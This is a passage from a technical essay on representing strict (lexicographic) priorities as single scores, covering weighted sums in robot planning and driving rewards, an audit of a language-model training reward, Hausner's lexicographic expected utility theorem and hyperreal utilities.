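Razzaq and colleagues prove that their weights for whole-number costs have no counterpart for continuous costs. Their proof uses the same argument about disjoint intervals that rules out a real-valued utility for lexicographic preferences on the plane. They infer that no weights guarantee the lexicographically best plan. This is right if one set of weights has to work for every problem, but it does not follow for a single known problem, and linear programs are an exception.

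Continuous costs are also a problem for a planner that compares the costs in order without adding them up. The planner generates candidate paths at random, so two paths almost never have exactly the same first cost, and the second cost would almost never affect the choice. Razzaq and colleagues therefore treat costs as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance ε.

Treating two plans' first costs as equal when they are within ε of each other can produce cycles. Suppose ε = 1 and three plans have the costs A = (0, 3), B = (0.8, 2) and C = (1.6, 1). B beats A on the second cost, and C beats B in the same way. But A beats C on the first cost, so no score can represent the ranking. Rounding the first cost to fixed steps avoids the cycle, but then 3.99 and 4.00 may count as different while 4.00 and 4.99 count as equal.

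Razzaq and colleagues instead measure the tolerance from the best first cost found so far. They keep every plan within ε of it and choose the one with the lowest second cost. With two costs, and apart from the planner's own search error, the chosen plan is at most ε worse than the true optimum on the first cost and no worse on the second.

This bound does not hold with three costs. For example, if ε = 0.1 for each cost and the plans are L = (1.00, 5, 1) and B = (1.05, 2, 100), the lexicographic optimum is L. Both plans pass the first filter, but L fails the second because its second cost exceeds B's by more than 0.1. The procedure therefore chooses B, whose third cost is 100 instead of 1 and could be arbitrarily high without changing the choice.

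They also tested weighted sums in a simulated workspace with two corridors, where clearance from obstacles had priority over path length. The upper corridor offered slightly more clearance and the lower one a shorter path. Clearance had a weight of 1 and path length had a weight of either 0.01 or 0.05. At 0.05, the planner tended to choose the lower corridor, which violates the priority. At 0.01, path length had so little influence on the search that the paths varied widely in length. The planner searched for 30 seconds, so this result does not prove that the weight of 0.01 has the wrong optimum. The tolerance method consistently chose the upper corridor and found short paths through it.

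### Rewards for driving rules

A self-driving car may have to break one traffic rule to obey a more important one. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) ranks trajectories by which rules they satisfy. Avoiding a collision comes first, followed by rules such as staying off the shoulder and keeping to the speed limits.

Each of the N rules has a robustness ρ, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule with some margin and negative when it breaks the rule. The reward adds aᴺ for satisfying the first rule, aᴺ⁻¹ for the second, and so on down to a for the last, where a is slightly above 2. It also adds the average robustness over all rules, which breaks ties. Veer and colleagues prove that if every robustness lies between −a/2 and a/2, a trajectory with a higher rank always gets a higher reward. This is the weight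 construction for criteria with only two levels, with the weights spaced slightly further apart to make room for the tie-breaker.

The ranking does not account for how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. If two trajectories both break the collision rule and otherwise satisfy the same rules, the one with the higher average robustness ranks higher. A better margin on speed can then make up for a worse collision.

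The planner uses a smoothed version of this reward because its optimiser follows slopes and cannot use a function that jumps from 0 to 1. Veer and colleagues replace each jump with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜᵖ), where p is the rule's robustness and c sets the steepness. Their theorem does not cover the smoothed reward, which can reverse the priority of the rules near a threshold. With two rules, a = 2.01 and c = 30 (the values they use to illustrate the reward), a trajectory that barely satisfies the first rule and clearly breaks the second, with robustness (0.01, −0.5), scores about 2.08. A trajectory that barely breaks the first and clearly satisfies the second, with robustness (−0.01, 0.5), scores higher, at about 3.97.

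The reversal again happens because the smooth curve has no step. It takes every value between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the first robustness changes the reward only slightly. A larger c narrows the range in which the reversal happens but cannot eliminate it. In six simulated scenarios, the planner broke lower-priority rules as intended. For example, it overtook on the shoulder when it was going too fast to stop and another car blocked the next lane.

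*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also builds a driving reward from a hierarchy. It scales the objectives from 0 to 1 and gives higher levels greater weights. Scaling limits the range R of the lower objectives but does not create a smallest step d for the higher ones. Where the reward measures a violation by degree, the weights set exchange rates between levels. But if an event such as a collision ends the drive, only that event counts towards the reward.

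### Auditing a "lexicographic" reward

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals. A second language model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on each of nine checklist items. Five are primary: grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method. The other four, which include writing and innovation, are secondary. The paper describes its reward as a strict hierarchy in which a proposal must satisfy the primary objectives before the secondary ones count.

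In the printed formula, the reward for a proposal that satisfies at least four primary items is the number of primary items it satisfies. For any other proposal, the reward is the total number of primary and secondary items it satisfies. The table compares this formula with a score that follows the weight construction. The secondary items together contribute at most 4, so a weight of 5 on each primary item is enough.

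| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward in *EvoIdeator* | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The highest possible reward, 7, goes to a proposal that fails two primary items. If its writer fixes one of them, the reward falls to 4. A proposal that meets no primary items can tie with one that meets four. The formula also fails as a tie-breaker, since secondary items no longer count once a proposal meets four primary ones.

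According to the paper, the design counts all items early in training to provide a richer signal and drops the secondary items later so that they don't dilute the primary ones. The weighted score would provide that richer signal without reversing the priority.

The trained model improved on most primary items, but this is weak evidence that the reward enforces a priority. On the test set, its first drafts met about 1.5 primary items on average, so most drafts fell in the range where all nine items count equally. The paper attributes the model's weaker results on innovation and length to the priority on rigour, but training raised the average innovation score for both first drafts and revised ones.

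### A test for a proposed score

These checks catch all of the failures above, and most need only a few lines of arithmetic.

1. Find the smallest step of each higher criterion. If a criterion is continuous and the lower ones still matter at each of its values, no score reproduces the strict ranking. Its designers then have to round the criterion, accept a tolerance or settle for an exchange rate.
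2. Improve a higher criterion by its smallest step and move everything below it from best to worst. The score must still rise. *EvoIdeator*'s reward fails here.
3. Hold the higher criteria fixed and improve a lower one. The score must rise here as well.
4. Compare the largest possible score with the limit of the number format, and check that the smallest difference survives rounding.
5. Repeat these checks on the function that the optimiser actually uses, including any smoothing or squashing.

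A single score that ranks sure outcomes correctly may still misrank lotteries. Because outcomes are weighted by their probabilities, two lotteries can differ in expected value on a higher criterion by less than the smallest step, and lower criteria can then outweigh that difference.

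## Representing a strict priority under risk

The delivery robot's designers can make the utility gap between injury and idleness as large as they like, but an expected-utility maximiser multiplies that gap by the probability of injury. Whatever gap they choose, the product is negligible if the probability is small enough.

### A penalty is an exchange rate

Suppose injury has the value −M, idleness 0 and delivery 1, and the robot maximises expected utility. If an attempted delivery ends in injury with probability p and succeeds otherwise, its expected utility is (1 − p) − pM. This exceeds the 0 for staying idle exactly when

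p < 1/(1 + M).

With M = 10, the robot attempts the delivery whenever the risk of injury is below about 9%. The threshold falls to just under 1% with M = 100 and to about one in a million with M = 1,000,000, but it stays above zero for any finite M.

The same penalty also determines how the robot trades injury risk against the chance of delivery for every other change in risk. A lottery with injury probability i and delivery probability d has expected utility d − Mi. With M = 100, the robot therefore accepts an additional 0.1 percentage points of injury risk whenever this raises the chance of delivery by more than 10 percentage points.

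Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to find a path past an unsafe region. The agent tries to minimise both risk, which is the share of the path inside the region, and the path's length. With a penalty on risk, the best path in their example cuts through the region because that route is shorter. Capping the risk at some level above zero gives the same result, since risk below the cap isn't penalised. If the agent minimises risk first and length second, it goes around the region.

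The weights for whole-number criteria would still work if probabilities also came in steps, such as whole percentages. M = 100 would then rank all lotteries over the robot's three outcomes correctly, because lowering the risk of injury by one percentage point adds 1 to the expected utility, while a lower chance of delivery can subtract at most 0.99. But mixing lotteries produces probabilities between the steps. A fair coin toss between a certain delivery and a delivery with a 1% risk of injury has a 0.5% risk of injury. Its expected utility is 0.495, so the robot prefers it to staying idle, even though idling carries no risk of injury.

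Squashing profits into the interval from −½ to ½ also changes how an agent ranks gambles. A profit of 0 gets the value 0, while profits of 10 and a million both get almost exactly ½. An agent that maximises the expected squashed value would therefore prefer 10 for certain to an even chance of a million or nothing. This is a serious distortion if the agent's designers care about expected profit.

### Debreu's argument applied to lotteries

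Giving up expected utility would not help the designers. No other formula that turns a lottery into a number can represent the strict priority, even one that squares the probabilities or jumps at thresholds, because the probability of injury is continuous and plays the same role as the higher criterion in Debreu's plane.

For every injury probability i below 1, "injury with probability i, otherwise delivery" is better than "injury with probability i, otherwise idle", and both are better than any lottery with a higher probability of injury. Each i would therefore need its own interval of utilities, as each x did in the plane, and there are again uncountably many such intervals.

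Some rankings that violate continuity still have a real-valued utility. A pessimist who judges a lottery by its worst possible outcome also violates continuity, since any mixture of delivery and injury is as bad as injury and no mixture ties with idleness. But a utility of 0 when the worst outcome is injury, 1 when it is idleness and 2 when it is delivery represents the pessimist's ranking of all lotteries. The pessimist also violates independence, because delivery is better than idleness but mixing the same chance of injury into both produces a tie. The robot's ranking satisfies independence, so vectors can represent it.

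### Hausner's theorem

Hausner dropped continuity and kept completeness, transitivity and independence. His result uses ordered vector spaces. An ordered vector space is a collection of objects that we can add together and multiply by real numbers, with a complete ranking that does not change when we add the same object to both sides of a comparison or multiply both by the same positive number. The real numbers are the simplest example, and pairs of real numbers in lexicographic order are another.

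The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a function U from lotteries to a lexicographically ordered vector space such that

- p ≽ q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q), and
- U(αp + (1 − α)q) = αU(p) + (1 − α)U(q) for every probability α.

The second condition makes U linear, so for a lottery with finitely many possible outcomes, each entry of U is the expected value of that entry over the outcomes. This is why the representation is called lexicographic expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the special case in which the ranking also satisfies continuity and U has a single entry.

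The theorem rests on a general result about ordered vector spaces that Hausner and Wendel published two years earlier in *Ordered vector spaces* (1952). They proved that the members of any such space can be represented by lists of real numbers, compared lexicographically. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) extends the result to rankings of any convex set, meaning any set that contains all mixtures of its members, such as the set of lotteries over a continuous range of outcomes. It also shows that a ranking that need not be complete corresponds to a collection of such lists, possibly infinite, and that one lottery is at least as good as another when every list in the collection ranks it at least as high.

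### How the proof finds the coordinates

The first step of the proof is to show that a comparison between two lotteries depends only on the direction of the difference between them. We can write each lottery as a list of probabilities and subtract one list from another. If p − q and r − s point in the same direction, meaning that p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive number λ, then p ≽ q exactly when r ≽ s.

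The proof starts by rearranging the equation to p + λs = q + λr and dividing both sides by 1 + λ, which makes each side a lottery. Mixing p with s therefore gives the same lottery as mixing q with r in the same proportion. If r ≽ s, independence implies that p mixed with r is at least as good as p mixed with s, and therefore at least as good as q mixed with r. Both mixtures contain r in the same proportion, so by independence p ≽ q. The argument in the other direction is the same.

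We can therefore rank the differences. A difference is positive if we can get it by subtracting a worse lottery from a better one and multiplying the result by a positive number. We count the difference between two equally good lotteries as zero. With this ranking, the differences form an ordered vector space.

The next step is to sort the positive differences by size. Two of them belong to the same class if some multiple of each exceeds the other. If no multiple of w exceeds v, then v is infinitely larger than w and belongs to a higher class. For the robot, the step from injury to idleness is infinitely larger than the step from idleness to delivery. In a lottery, even a tiny chance of idleness instead of injury therefore outweighs near-certain delivery instead of idleness.

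Each class then supplies one coordinate. We choose a positive difference e from the class as its unit. For any other difference v in the class, the coordinate is the unique real number c at which the multiples of e go from smaller than v to larger. The remainder v − ce is either zero or infinitely smaller than e. If it is not zero, we measure it with the unit of a lower class, and so on.

For the robot, we can use idleness minus injury as the higher unit and delivery minus idleness as the lower one. The difference between any two of its lotteries p and q is then

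(reduction in injury probability) × (idleness − injury) + (increase in delivery probability) × (delivery − idleness).

The two coordinates are the changes in the two probabilities that the designers compare in order. If there are infinitely many classes, there may always be another remainder, and we need Hausner and Wendel's theorem to show that a consistent choice of coordinates exists.

The classes also let us extend the result that no formula can rank the robot's lotteries. Suppose a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and the positive difference a − b is infinitely larger than the positive difference c − d. For each t between 0 and 1, the lottery ta + (1 − t)b can be mixed half and half with either c or d. The mixture with c is better, but any increase in t outweighs a switch from c to d. Each value of t therefore needs its own interval of utility that overlaps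 no other. There are uncountably many values of t, but the real line can hold only countably many non-overlapping intervals. A ranking that satisfies these three axioms therefore either has an expected utility or has no real-valued utility at all.

### Three lotteries for the robot

The utilities (−1, 0) for injury, (0, 0) for idleness and (0, 1) for delivery represent the robot's ranking. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of injury, and the second is the probability of delivery. The table compares this vector with a single number based on a penalty.

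| Lottery | Expected utility vector | Place in the strict ranking | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% injury, 99% delivery | (−0.01, 0.99) | 2 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| B: 1% injury, 99% idle | (−0.01, 0) | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| C: 0.9% injury, 99.1% idle | (−0.009, 0) | 1 | −0.9 | −9 |

A and B tie on the first entry, so the second decides and A is better. C beats both on the first entry, so it ranks highest even though it never leads to a delivery. A penalty of 100 wrongly ranks A above C. Any penalty above 990 ranks these three lotteries correctly, but if the risk of injury in C were 0.999%, the penalty would have to exceed 99,000.

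Preferring C to A means giving up an almost certain delivery to reduce the risk of injury by a tenth of a percentage point. This preference, which may seem extreme, follows from independence and the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, which looks weaker because it only compares safe lotteries with unsafe ones. Both A and C contain a 0.9% chance of injury. In the remaining 99.1% of cases, C leaves the robot idle, whereas A leads to injury about one time in a thousand and to delivery otherwise. Safety First implies that idleness is better than this gamble. By independence, mixing the same 0.9% chance of injury into both does not change their order, so C is better than A. Anyone who accepts both axioms must therefore compare the probabilities of injury first, even when neither lottery is safe.

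Shakerinava and colleagues use this to prove a version of the theorem in which the vector has exactly two entries. They assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, continuity for lotteries over safe outcomes, Safety First, and at least two safe outcomes that are not equally good. The unsafe outcome then has utility (−1, 0), and each safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

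They describe the second entry of a lottery's utility as the expected utility given safety, but it is that number multiplied by the probability of safety. Lottery A is safe with probability 0.99 and always delivers when it is safe, so its expected utility given safety is 1 and its second entry is 0.99. Both quantities give the same ranking, because the second entry matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal.

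### Which rescalings preserve the ranking

With two entries, more rescalings preserve the ranking than with an ordinary expected utility. We can replace (u₁, u₂) by

(a·u₁ + constant, c·u₁ + b·u₂ + constant),

where a and b are positive and c is any real number. In matrix form, we multiply the vector by a matrix with the rows (a, 0) and (c, b) and add a constant vector. Such a matrix is called lower-triangular because every entry above its diagonal is zero. For vectors of any finite length, the permitted matrices are the lower-triangular ones with positive numbers on the diagonal.

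Adding a multiple of the first entry to the second doesn't change the order of the lotteries, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, and then both lotteries get the same addition. For example, with a = b = 1 and c = −50, injury changes from (−1, 0) to (−1, 50), while idleness and delivery keep their utilities. Injury now has by far the highest second entry, but the three lotteries get the vectors (−0.01, 1.49), (−0.01, 0.5) and (−0.009, 0.45), which are in the same order as before. The second entry for injury therefore has no meaning of its own and can't be read as the value of an injury in terms of deliveries.

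Adding even a small multiple of the second entry to the first is not allowed. If we add a thousandth of it, the first entries become −1 for injury, 0 for idleness and 0.001 for delivery. This is equivalent to scoring injury at −1,000, idleness at 0 and delivery at 1, so the robot would attempt any delivery with an injury risk below 1 in 1,001.

McCarthy and colleagues prove the corresponding uniqueness result for lists of any length, but only for minimal lists, where deleting any entry would change the ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues omit this condition from their statement of the general theorem. The condition is necessary because (u, 0) and (0, u) represent the same ranking, but no lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal turns (0, u) into (u, 0).

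### How many coordinates a ranking needs

If there are n possible outcomes, the vector needs at most n − 1 entries. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so n − 1 of them determine the last, and the differences between lotteries form a space with n − 1 dimensions. Differences from separate classes are linearly independent, because the largest dominates any weighted sum of them, so the sum cannot be zero. There are therefore at most n − 1 classes. The robot has three outcomes, so its vector needs at most two entries, and its strict priority uses both. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, credits Hausner with the observation that if the lotteries have finitely many dimensions, so does the utility.

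With infinitely many outcomes, the vector may need infinitely many entries. Suppose the outcomes are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and each is infinitely better than the one before. Then even a one-in-a-million chance of x₅, with x₀ otherwise, is better than x₄ for certain. To compare two lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, we find the highest-numbered outcome whose probability differs between them. We prefer the lottery that makes this outcome more likely.

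This ranking is complete, because two different lotteries of this kind always have such an outcome. It is transitive, and it satisfies independence for the same reason as the robot's ranking. But the step from x₁ to x₂ is infinitely larger than the step from x₀ to x₁, and each later step is infinitely larger than the one before it. The steps fall into infinitely many classes, so no vector of finite length can represent the ranking.

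The list of coordinates in this example has no first entry, because there is no highest outcome. Any two of these lotteries can still be compared, because they differ in only finitely many entries, one of which comes first. The general theorem allows such lists and requires only that whenever two utilities differ, there is an earliest entry where they do. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the priorities can have any order. For example, there could be another level of priority between any two, just as there is another rational number between any two rational numbers.

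Some recent restatements of Hausner's theorem assume that the utility vector has finitely many entries. Shakerinava and colleagues, for example, state that completeness, transitivity and independence hold if and only if a utility vector of some finite length represents the preferences. This is correct for finitely many outcomes, but they put no limit on the number of outcomes, and the ranking of x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on is a counterexample. Their general theorem for sequences of events has the same gap, because the sequences can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem about a single unsafe outcome is correct even for infinitely many outcomes, because its assumptions fix the vector's length at two.

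### Fishburn's derivation and Nakamura's limit on the number of levels

Hausner's proof shows that the coordinates exist but gives no general method for calculating them. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation. It sorts preference intervals, each containing all the options between a better one and a worse one, into classes that account for the levels of the hierarchy. All but one of Hausner's axioms are enough for this step, and adding the last one gives Hausner's theorem.

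Nakamura follows Fishburn's approach and shows how to assign numbers within one interval. In an interval with x at the top and y at the bottom, each option z in between has a threshold λ such that a mixture of x and y is better than z if its probability of x is above λ, and worse if that probability is below λ. This threshold is the utility of z within the interval.

This construction also works for the robot because, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, it does not need an exact tie at the threshold. In the interval from injury to delivery, a gamble between the two is worse than idleness at every probability of delivery below 1, so the threshold for idleness is 1. Injury therefore gets 0, and idleness and delivery both get 1. These values are the first entry of the robot's utility, apart from a constant. Since idleness and delivery have the same value here, the second entry comes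 from the interval between them, where idleness gets 0 and delivery gets 1.

Fishburn kept the number of entries finite by imposing a condition on the hierarchy of intervals. Nakamura objects that this condition is not directly about preferences and proposes one that is. Nakamura's axiom concerns chains of lotteries, each better than the next, in which every gap between neighbours is infinitely larger than the gap below it. For a whole number n, the axiom rules out chains with more than n such gaps. With n = 1, it is half of the Archimedean axiom, and given independence this half implies the other. A vector with at most n entries represents a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and Nakamura's axiom. The axiom is therefore the condition that the finite restatements of Hausner's theorem need when there are infinitely many outcomes.

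### Continuity on part of the domain

In many applications, the designers already know which outcomes make continuity fail. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, shows that we can then construct the vector using only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. (Non-Archimedean means that one positive quantity exceeds every whole-number multiple of another.) He assumes that continuity holds for a set of ordinary outcomes and that there are also finitely many special outcomes x₁, …, xₙ. Any chance of a special outcome, however small, is better than every lottery over the ordinary outcomes and the special outcomes ranked below it.

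The construction starts with an ordinary expected utility u for lotteries over ordinary outcomes and adds the special outcomes one at a time. A lottery that gives x₁ with probability p and otherwise an ordinary lottery y has the utility

(p, (1 − p)·u(y)).

If a lottery gives x₂ with probability p and otherwise a lottery y over the lower outcomes, its utility is a vector whose first entry is p and whose remaining entries are 1 − p times the vector already assigned to y. After n such steps, the vector has n + 1 entries. The central lemma in the proof is that a lottery with a higher probability of the best special outcome is preferred, whatever happens otherwise.

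Safety First describes the case where the one special outcome is infinitely bad instead of infinitely good. A lottery that results in injury with probability p and otherwise gives a safe lottery y has the utility (−p, (1 − p)·u(y)), the same vector that Shakerinava and colleagues derive.

Neither theorem covers injuries of different severity that the designers want to weigh against each other. Suppose a severe injury is ten times as bad as a light one, and avoiding either has strict priority over delivery. The two injuries then belong to the same level, where the ranking is continuous, but are not equally bad. Hausner's theorem allows this, since the first entry can be −1 for the light injury and −10 for the severe one.

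Herzberg mentions military strategy as an application. A commander might risk nearly everything to win a war, and risk all supplies to conserve manpower. If the commander treats these as strict priorities, even a small increase in the probability of victory outweighs any loss of life, and even a small reduction in expected deaths outweighs any amount of supplies. Herzberg also mentions legal norms of different importance and Pascal's wager, where any positive chance of salvation outweighs all worldly goods.

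The hierarchy can also be over probability distributions instead of outcomes. *A Survey on Axiomatic Development of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Hyogo, 2009) reviews a model by Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel in which an agent has an ordered list of probability distributions and uses the second only when two actions have equal expected utility under the first.

### Relaxing independence

Nakamura's main theorem weakens independence to betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks strictly between them. It also assumes a limited form of independence, which applies when a comparison satisfies part of the Archimedean axiom, and an adapted limit on the number of levels. These axioms hold if and only if a vector of at most n quasilinear utilities represents the ranking. Quasilinear means that the k-th entry of a mixture is the weighted average of the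 k-th entries of its two components whenever the components tie on all earlier entries and differ on the k-th. If they differ on an earlier entry, the k-th entry need not be this average.

Nakamura gives the example of an investor who ranks gambles by expected return and breaks ties by choosing the less spread-out gamble. If she measures spread by variance, her ranking still satisfies full independence, although the variance of a mixture is not generally the average of the variances. Variance is the expected square of the return minus the square of the expected return, so when two gambles have the same expected return, comparing their variances amounts to comparing their expected squares, which are linear in the probabilities. Her ranking therefore has the linear utility (x, −x²) for a return of x.

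This may not work if she uses another measure of spread, such as the average distance from the expected return. That distance is 1 for an even chance of winning or losing 1, and 2 for an even chance of winning or losing 2, so she prefers the first gamble. Now mix each gamble half and half with a certain gain of 10. Both mixtures have an expected return of 5, and both have an average distance of 5 because the original gambles' returns are all below 5. She is now indifferent, which violates independence. Her ranking has a quasilinear representation but no linear one. A strict priority under risk can therefore have a vector of utilities even when the lower criterion is not an expected value, but we then cannot calculate a lottery's vector by averaging over its outcomes.

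### Thrall's applications and games without an equilibrium

R. M. Thrall wrote the article on applications that follows Hausner's in *Decision Processes*, and concluded that "non-Archimedean utilities are perfectly satisfactory for game theory". In *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, also published in 1971, Fishburn shows that this is wrong even for very small games. He reports that later authors had repeated the claim until it became accepted, and that he had believed it himself.

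One of his games fits the following story. An inspector checks one of two sites, and a smuggler uses one of them. The inspector wants above all to catch the smuggler at site 1, and catching him at site 2 counts only when this does not decide. The smuggler has exactly opposite preferences. The inspector's utilities are:

| | Smuggler uses site 1 | Smuggler uses site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks site 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
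| Inspector checks site 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both players may choose at random. In an equilibrium, neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. This game has no equilibrium. If the smuggler uses site 1 with any positive probability, the inspector does best by always checking site 1, but then the smuggler does best by always using site 2. If the smuggler always uses site 2, the inspector does best by always checking site 2, but then the smuggler does best by switching to site 1.

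The inspector has no best cautious strategy either. If she checks site 1 with a small probability a > 0, the smuggler avoids it, which guarantees her the utility (0, 1 − a). Lowering a improves this guarantee as long as a stays positive, but at a = 0 the smuggler can safely use site 1 and her guarantee drops to (0, 0).

If catching the smuggler at site 1 is worth a finite number M and catching him at site 2 is worth 1, the game does have an equilibrium, in which both players choose site 1 with probability 1/(1 + M). The robot's break-even risk has the same formula. As M grows, the probability approaches zero, but at zero the strategies are no longer in equilibrium, so treating a strict priority as the limit of ever larger penalties would give the wrong answer here.

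Some of the standard theory still holds. Fishburn proves that if a two-player game of this kind has several equilibria, they are all equally good, and the players can combine strategies from different ones. But he also constructs a game that has no equilibrium even though both players have a best cautious strategy, and he concludes that game theory without the Archimedean axiom is rather barren. A player with finitely many actions still always has a best reply to a fixed opponent, because she can find the actions that are best on the first entry, choose among them by the second, and so on. The same holds for a robot choosing alone among finitely many actions with known risks.

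## Replacing vectors by infinitesimal and hyperreal numbers

The robot's designers need a vector because no real-valued function of the probabilities of injury and delivery ranks every pair in the right order. A single number is enough if it can come from a larger number system that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic and contains an infinitesimal, a positive number ε smaller than every positive real number. We can then replace the pair (a, b), in which a has strict priority, with a + εb.

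### Why a + εb preserves the order

Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, proves this by comparing two pairs of real numbers, (a, b) and (a′, b′). Suppose first that a > a′. Then a + εb is larger than a′ + εb′ exactly when

a − a′ > ε(b′ − b).

The left side is a positive real number. The right side is a real multiple of ε, so it is smaller than every positive real number, and the inequality holds for all b and b′. If a = a′, the two sums differ by ε(b − b′), which has the same sign as b − b′. The sums therefore have exactly the lexicographic order of the pairs.

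The proof requires b to be finite, meaning that some whole number exceeds its size. Every real number is finite, so b can be a profit with no upper limit, and we don't have to squash it. But the larger system also contains infinite numbers such as 1/ε. If b could take that value, εb would be 1, and (0, 1/ε) would tie with (1, 0). Different values of a must also differ by more than an infinitesimal, or b could outweigh the difference.

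For three real criteria r, s and t, in order of priority, we first combine the lower two into s + εt, which is finite. We then multiply this by ε and add r to get r + εs + ε²t. Repeating this for n criteria turns any utility vector of finite length into a single hyperreal number, r₁ + εr₂ + … + εⁿ⁻¹rₙ.

Giving the lower criterion the weight ε is equivalent to giving the higher one the infinite weight 1/ε. Any nonzero real difference in the higher criterion then outweighs any real difference in the lower one, so the higher criterion no longer needs a smallest step. Debreu's impossibility argument requires a rational number between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). It fails here because these utilities are x and x + ε, and no real number lies strictly between them.

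### The robot's lotteries in the new arithmetic

Let injury have utility −1, idleness 0 and delivery ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. A 1% chance of injury with delivery otherwise has expected utility −0.01 + 0.99ε, and a 0.9% chance of injury with idleness otherwise has expected utility −0.009. The second is larger by 0.001 − 0.99ε, which is positive, so the robot prefers it, as the strict priority requires. A real-valued penalty for injury would have to grow as the two risks got closer, but the same ε works for any positive real difference between them.

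Dividing all the utilities by ε gives delivery a value of 1 and injury a penalty of M = 1/ε. The break-even risk 1/(1 + M) becomes ε/(1 + ε), which is infinitesimal. If all probabilities are real, the robot therefore prefers attempting a delivery to staying idle only when the risk of injury is exactly zero.

At the break-even risk, the attempt is exactly as good as doing nothing. The continuity axiom requires some probability to produce such a tie, but no real probability could. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, assumes a weaker form of continuity, in which the probability that produces the tie can come from the larger number system. Together with completeness, transitivity and independence for lotteries with such probabilities, this axiom implies an expected utility with values in the larger system.

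The game between the inspector and the smuggler also has an equilibrium if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Suppose catching the smuggler is worth 1 at site 1 and an infinitesimal ε at site 2. If he uses site 1 with probability ε/(1 + ε), checking either site is worth ε/(1 + ε) to the inspector, so she has no reason to change her strategy. Likewise, he has no reason to change his if she checks site 1 with that probability. Fishburn's result that the game has no equilibrium still holds for real probabilities. The new equilibrium requires strategies with infinitesimal probabilities, and no physical coin is known to have an infinitesimal chance of landing heads.

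*Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Tschantz, 2023) applies hyperreal utilities to people deciding whether to answer a survey. Differential privacy limits how much one person's answer can change the probabilities of the published results. If people's utilities are real and bounded, some payment can persuade them to take part. Kohli and Tschantz construct cases with hyperreal utilities in which no payment is enough. This can happen if taking part raises the probability of an infinitely bad consequence by a real amount.

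In other cases, people take part only under the pure version of the guarantee, which limits the change in each probability to a fixed factor, so an impossible result stays impossible. The looser version also allows a small additive change, which can give a catastrophe a positive probability.

### Constructing the hyperreal numbers

To show that a number such as ε can exist without contradiction, Rizza uses the compactness theorem of logic. It implies that if every finite part of a list of first-order statements can be true in some structure, one structure makes the whole list true. (First-order statements about numbers can refer to all numbers, but not to all sets of numbers.)

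Rizza's list contains every true first-order statement about the arithmetic and order of the real numbers, along with the statement c > r for each real number r. Any finite part of the list mentions only finitely many values of r, so an ordinary real number can serve as c. By compactness, some system makes the whole list true. In it, c exceeds every real number, so 1/c is a positive infinitesimal.

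The same method shows that every preference relation has a utility in some extension of the real numbers. We name a number for each option and list the equalities and inequalities that these numbers must satisfy. Real numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list, because it concerns finitely many options and a finite ranking always has a real-valued utility. Rizza credits a general theorem of this kind to Skala, whose book on the subject appeared in 1975, and a more concise presentation to Narens. The theorem applies even to the ordering ω₁, which no countable list of real utilities can represent. But since every ranking has such a utility, we learn nothing about a particular preference from knowing that it has one.

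Rizza's own result covers fewer rankings but gives a simple formula. It applies to rankings that, like the plane, consist of a line of cells, each with its own real-valued utility. Any positive infinitesimal ε then gives a utility of the form a + εb, whereas Skala's theorem uses a particular extension of the real numbers.

The other standard construction is the ultrapower, which represents each hyperreal number by an infinite sequence of real numbers. We add and multiply sequences term by term. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, and no finite set is large. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … therefore represents either 1 or −1, depending on whether the set of odd positions or the set of even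 positions is large.

Hammond finds such choices too counterintuitive for decision theory. If we split the positions into a million classes by putting every millionth position in the same class, exactly one class counts as large, although it contains only one in a million of the positions.

We can avoid the ultrafilter by treating two sequences as equal when they agree from some position onwards. Then 1, −1, 1, −1, … is neither larger nor smaller than 0, and division is not always possible. But numbers of the form a + εb with real a and b are still ordered lexicographically, and Rizza recovers almost all of his results this way.

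### Hammond's smaller number system

Hammond argues for using the smallest number system that allows the necessary calculations. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he uses the field ℝ(ε), formed by adding one infinitesimal, ε, to the real numbers and closing the set under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its members are ratios of polynomials in ε, such as (ε − 2ε²)/(1 + ε).

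We call such a ratio positive if it is positive for all small enough positive real values of ε. The ratio above is positive because r − 2r² is positive for every r between 0 and ½. The ratio has the same sign as the first non-zero coefficient of the numerator divided by that of the denominator, so the order is in effect lexicographic.

Using an infinitesimal weight ε therefore means comparing each pair of options with a real weight that is small enough for that pair.

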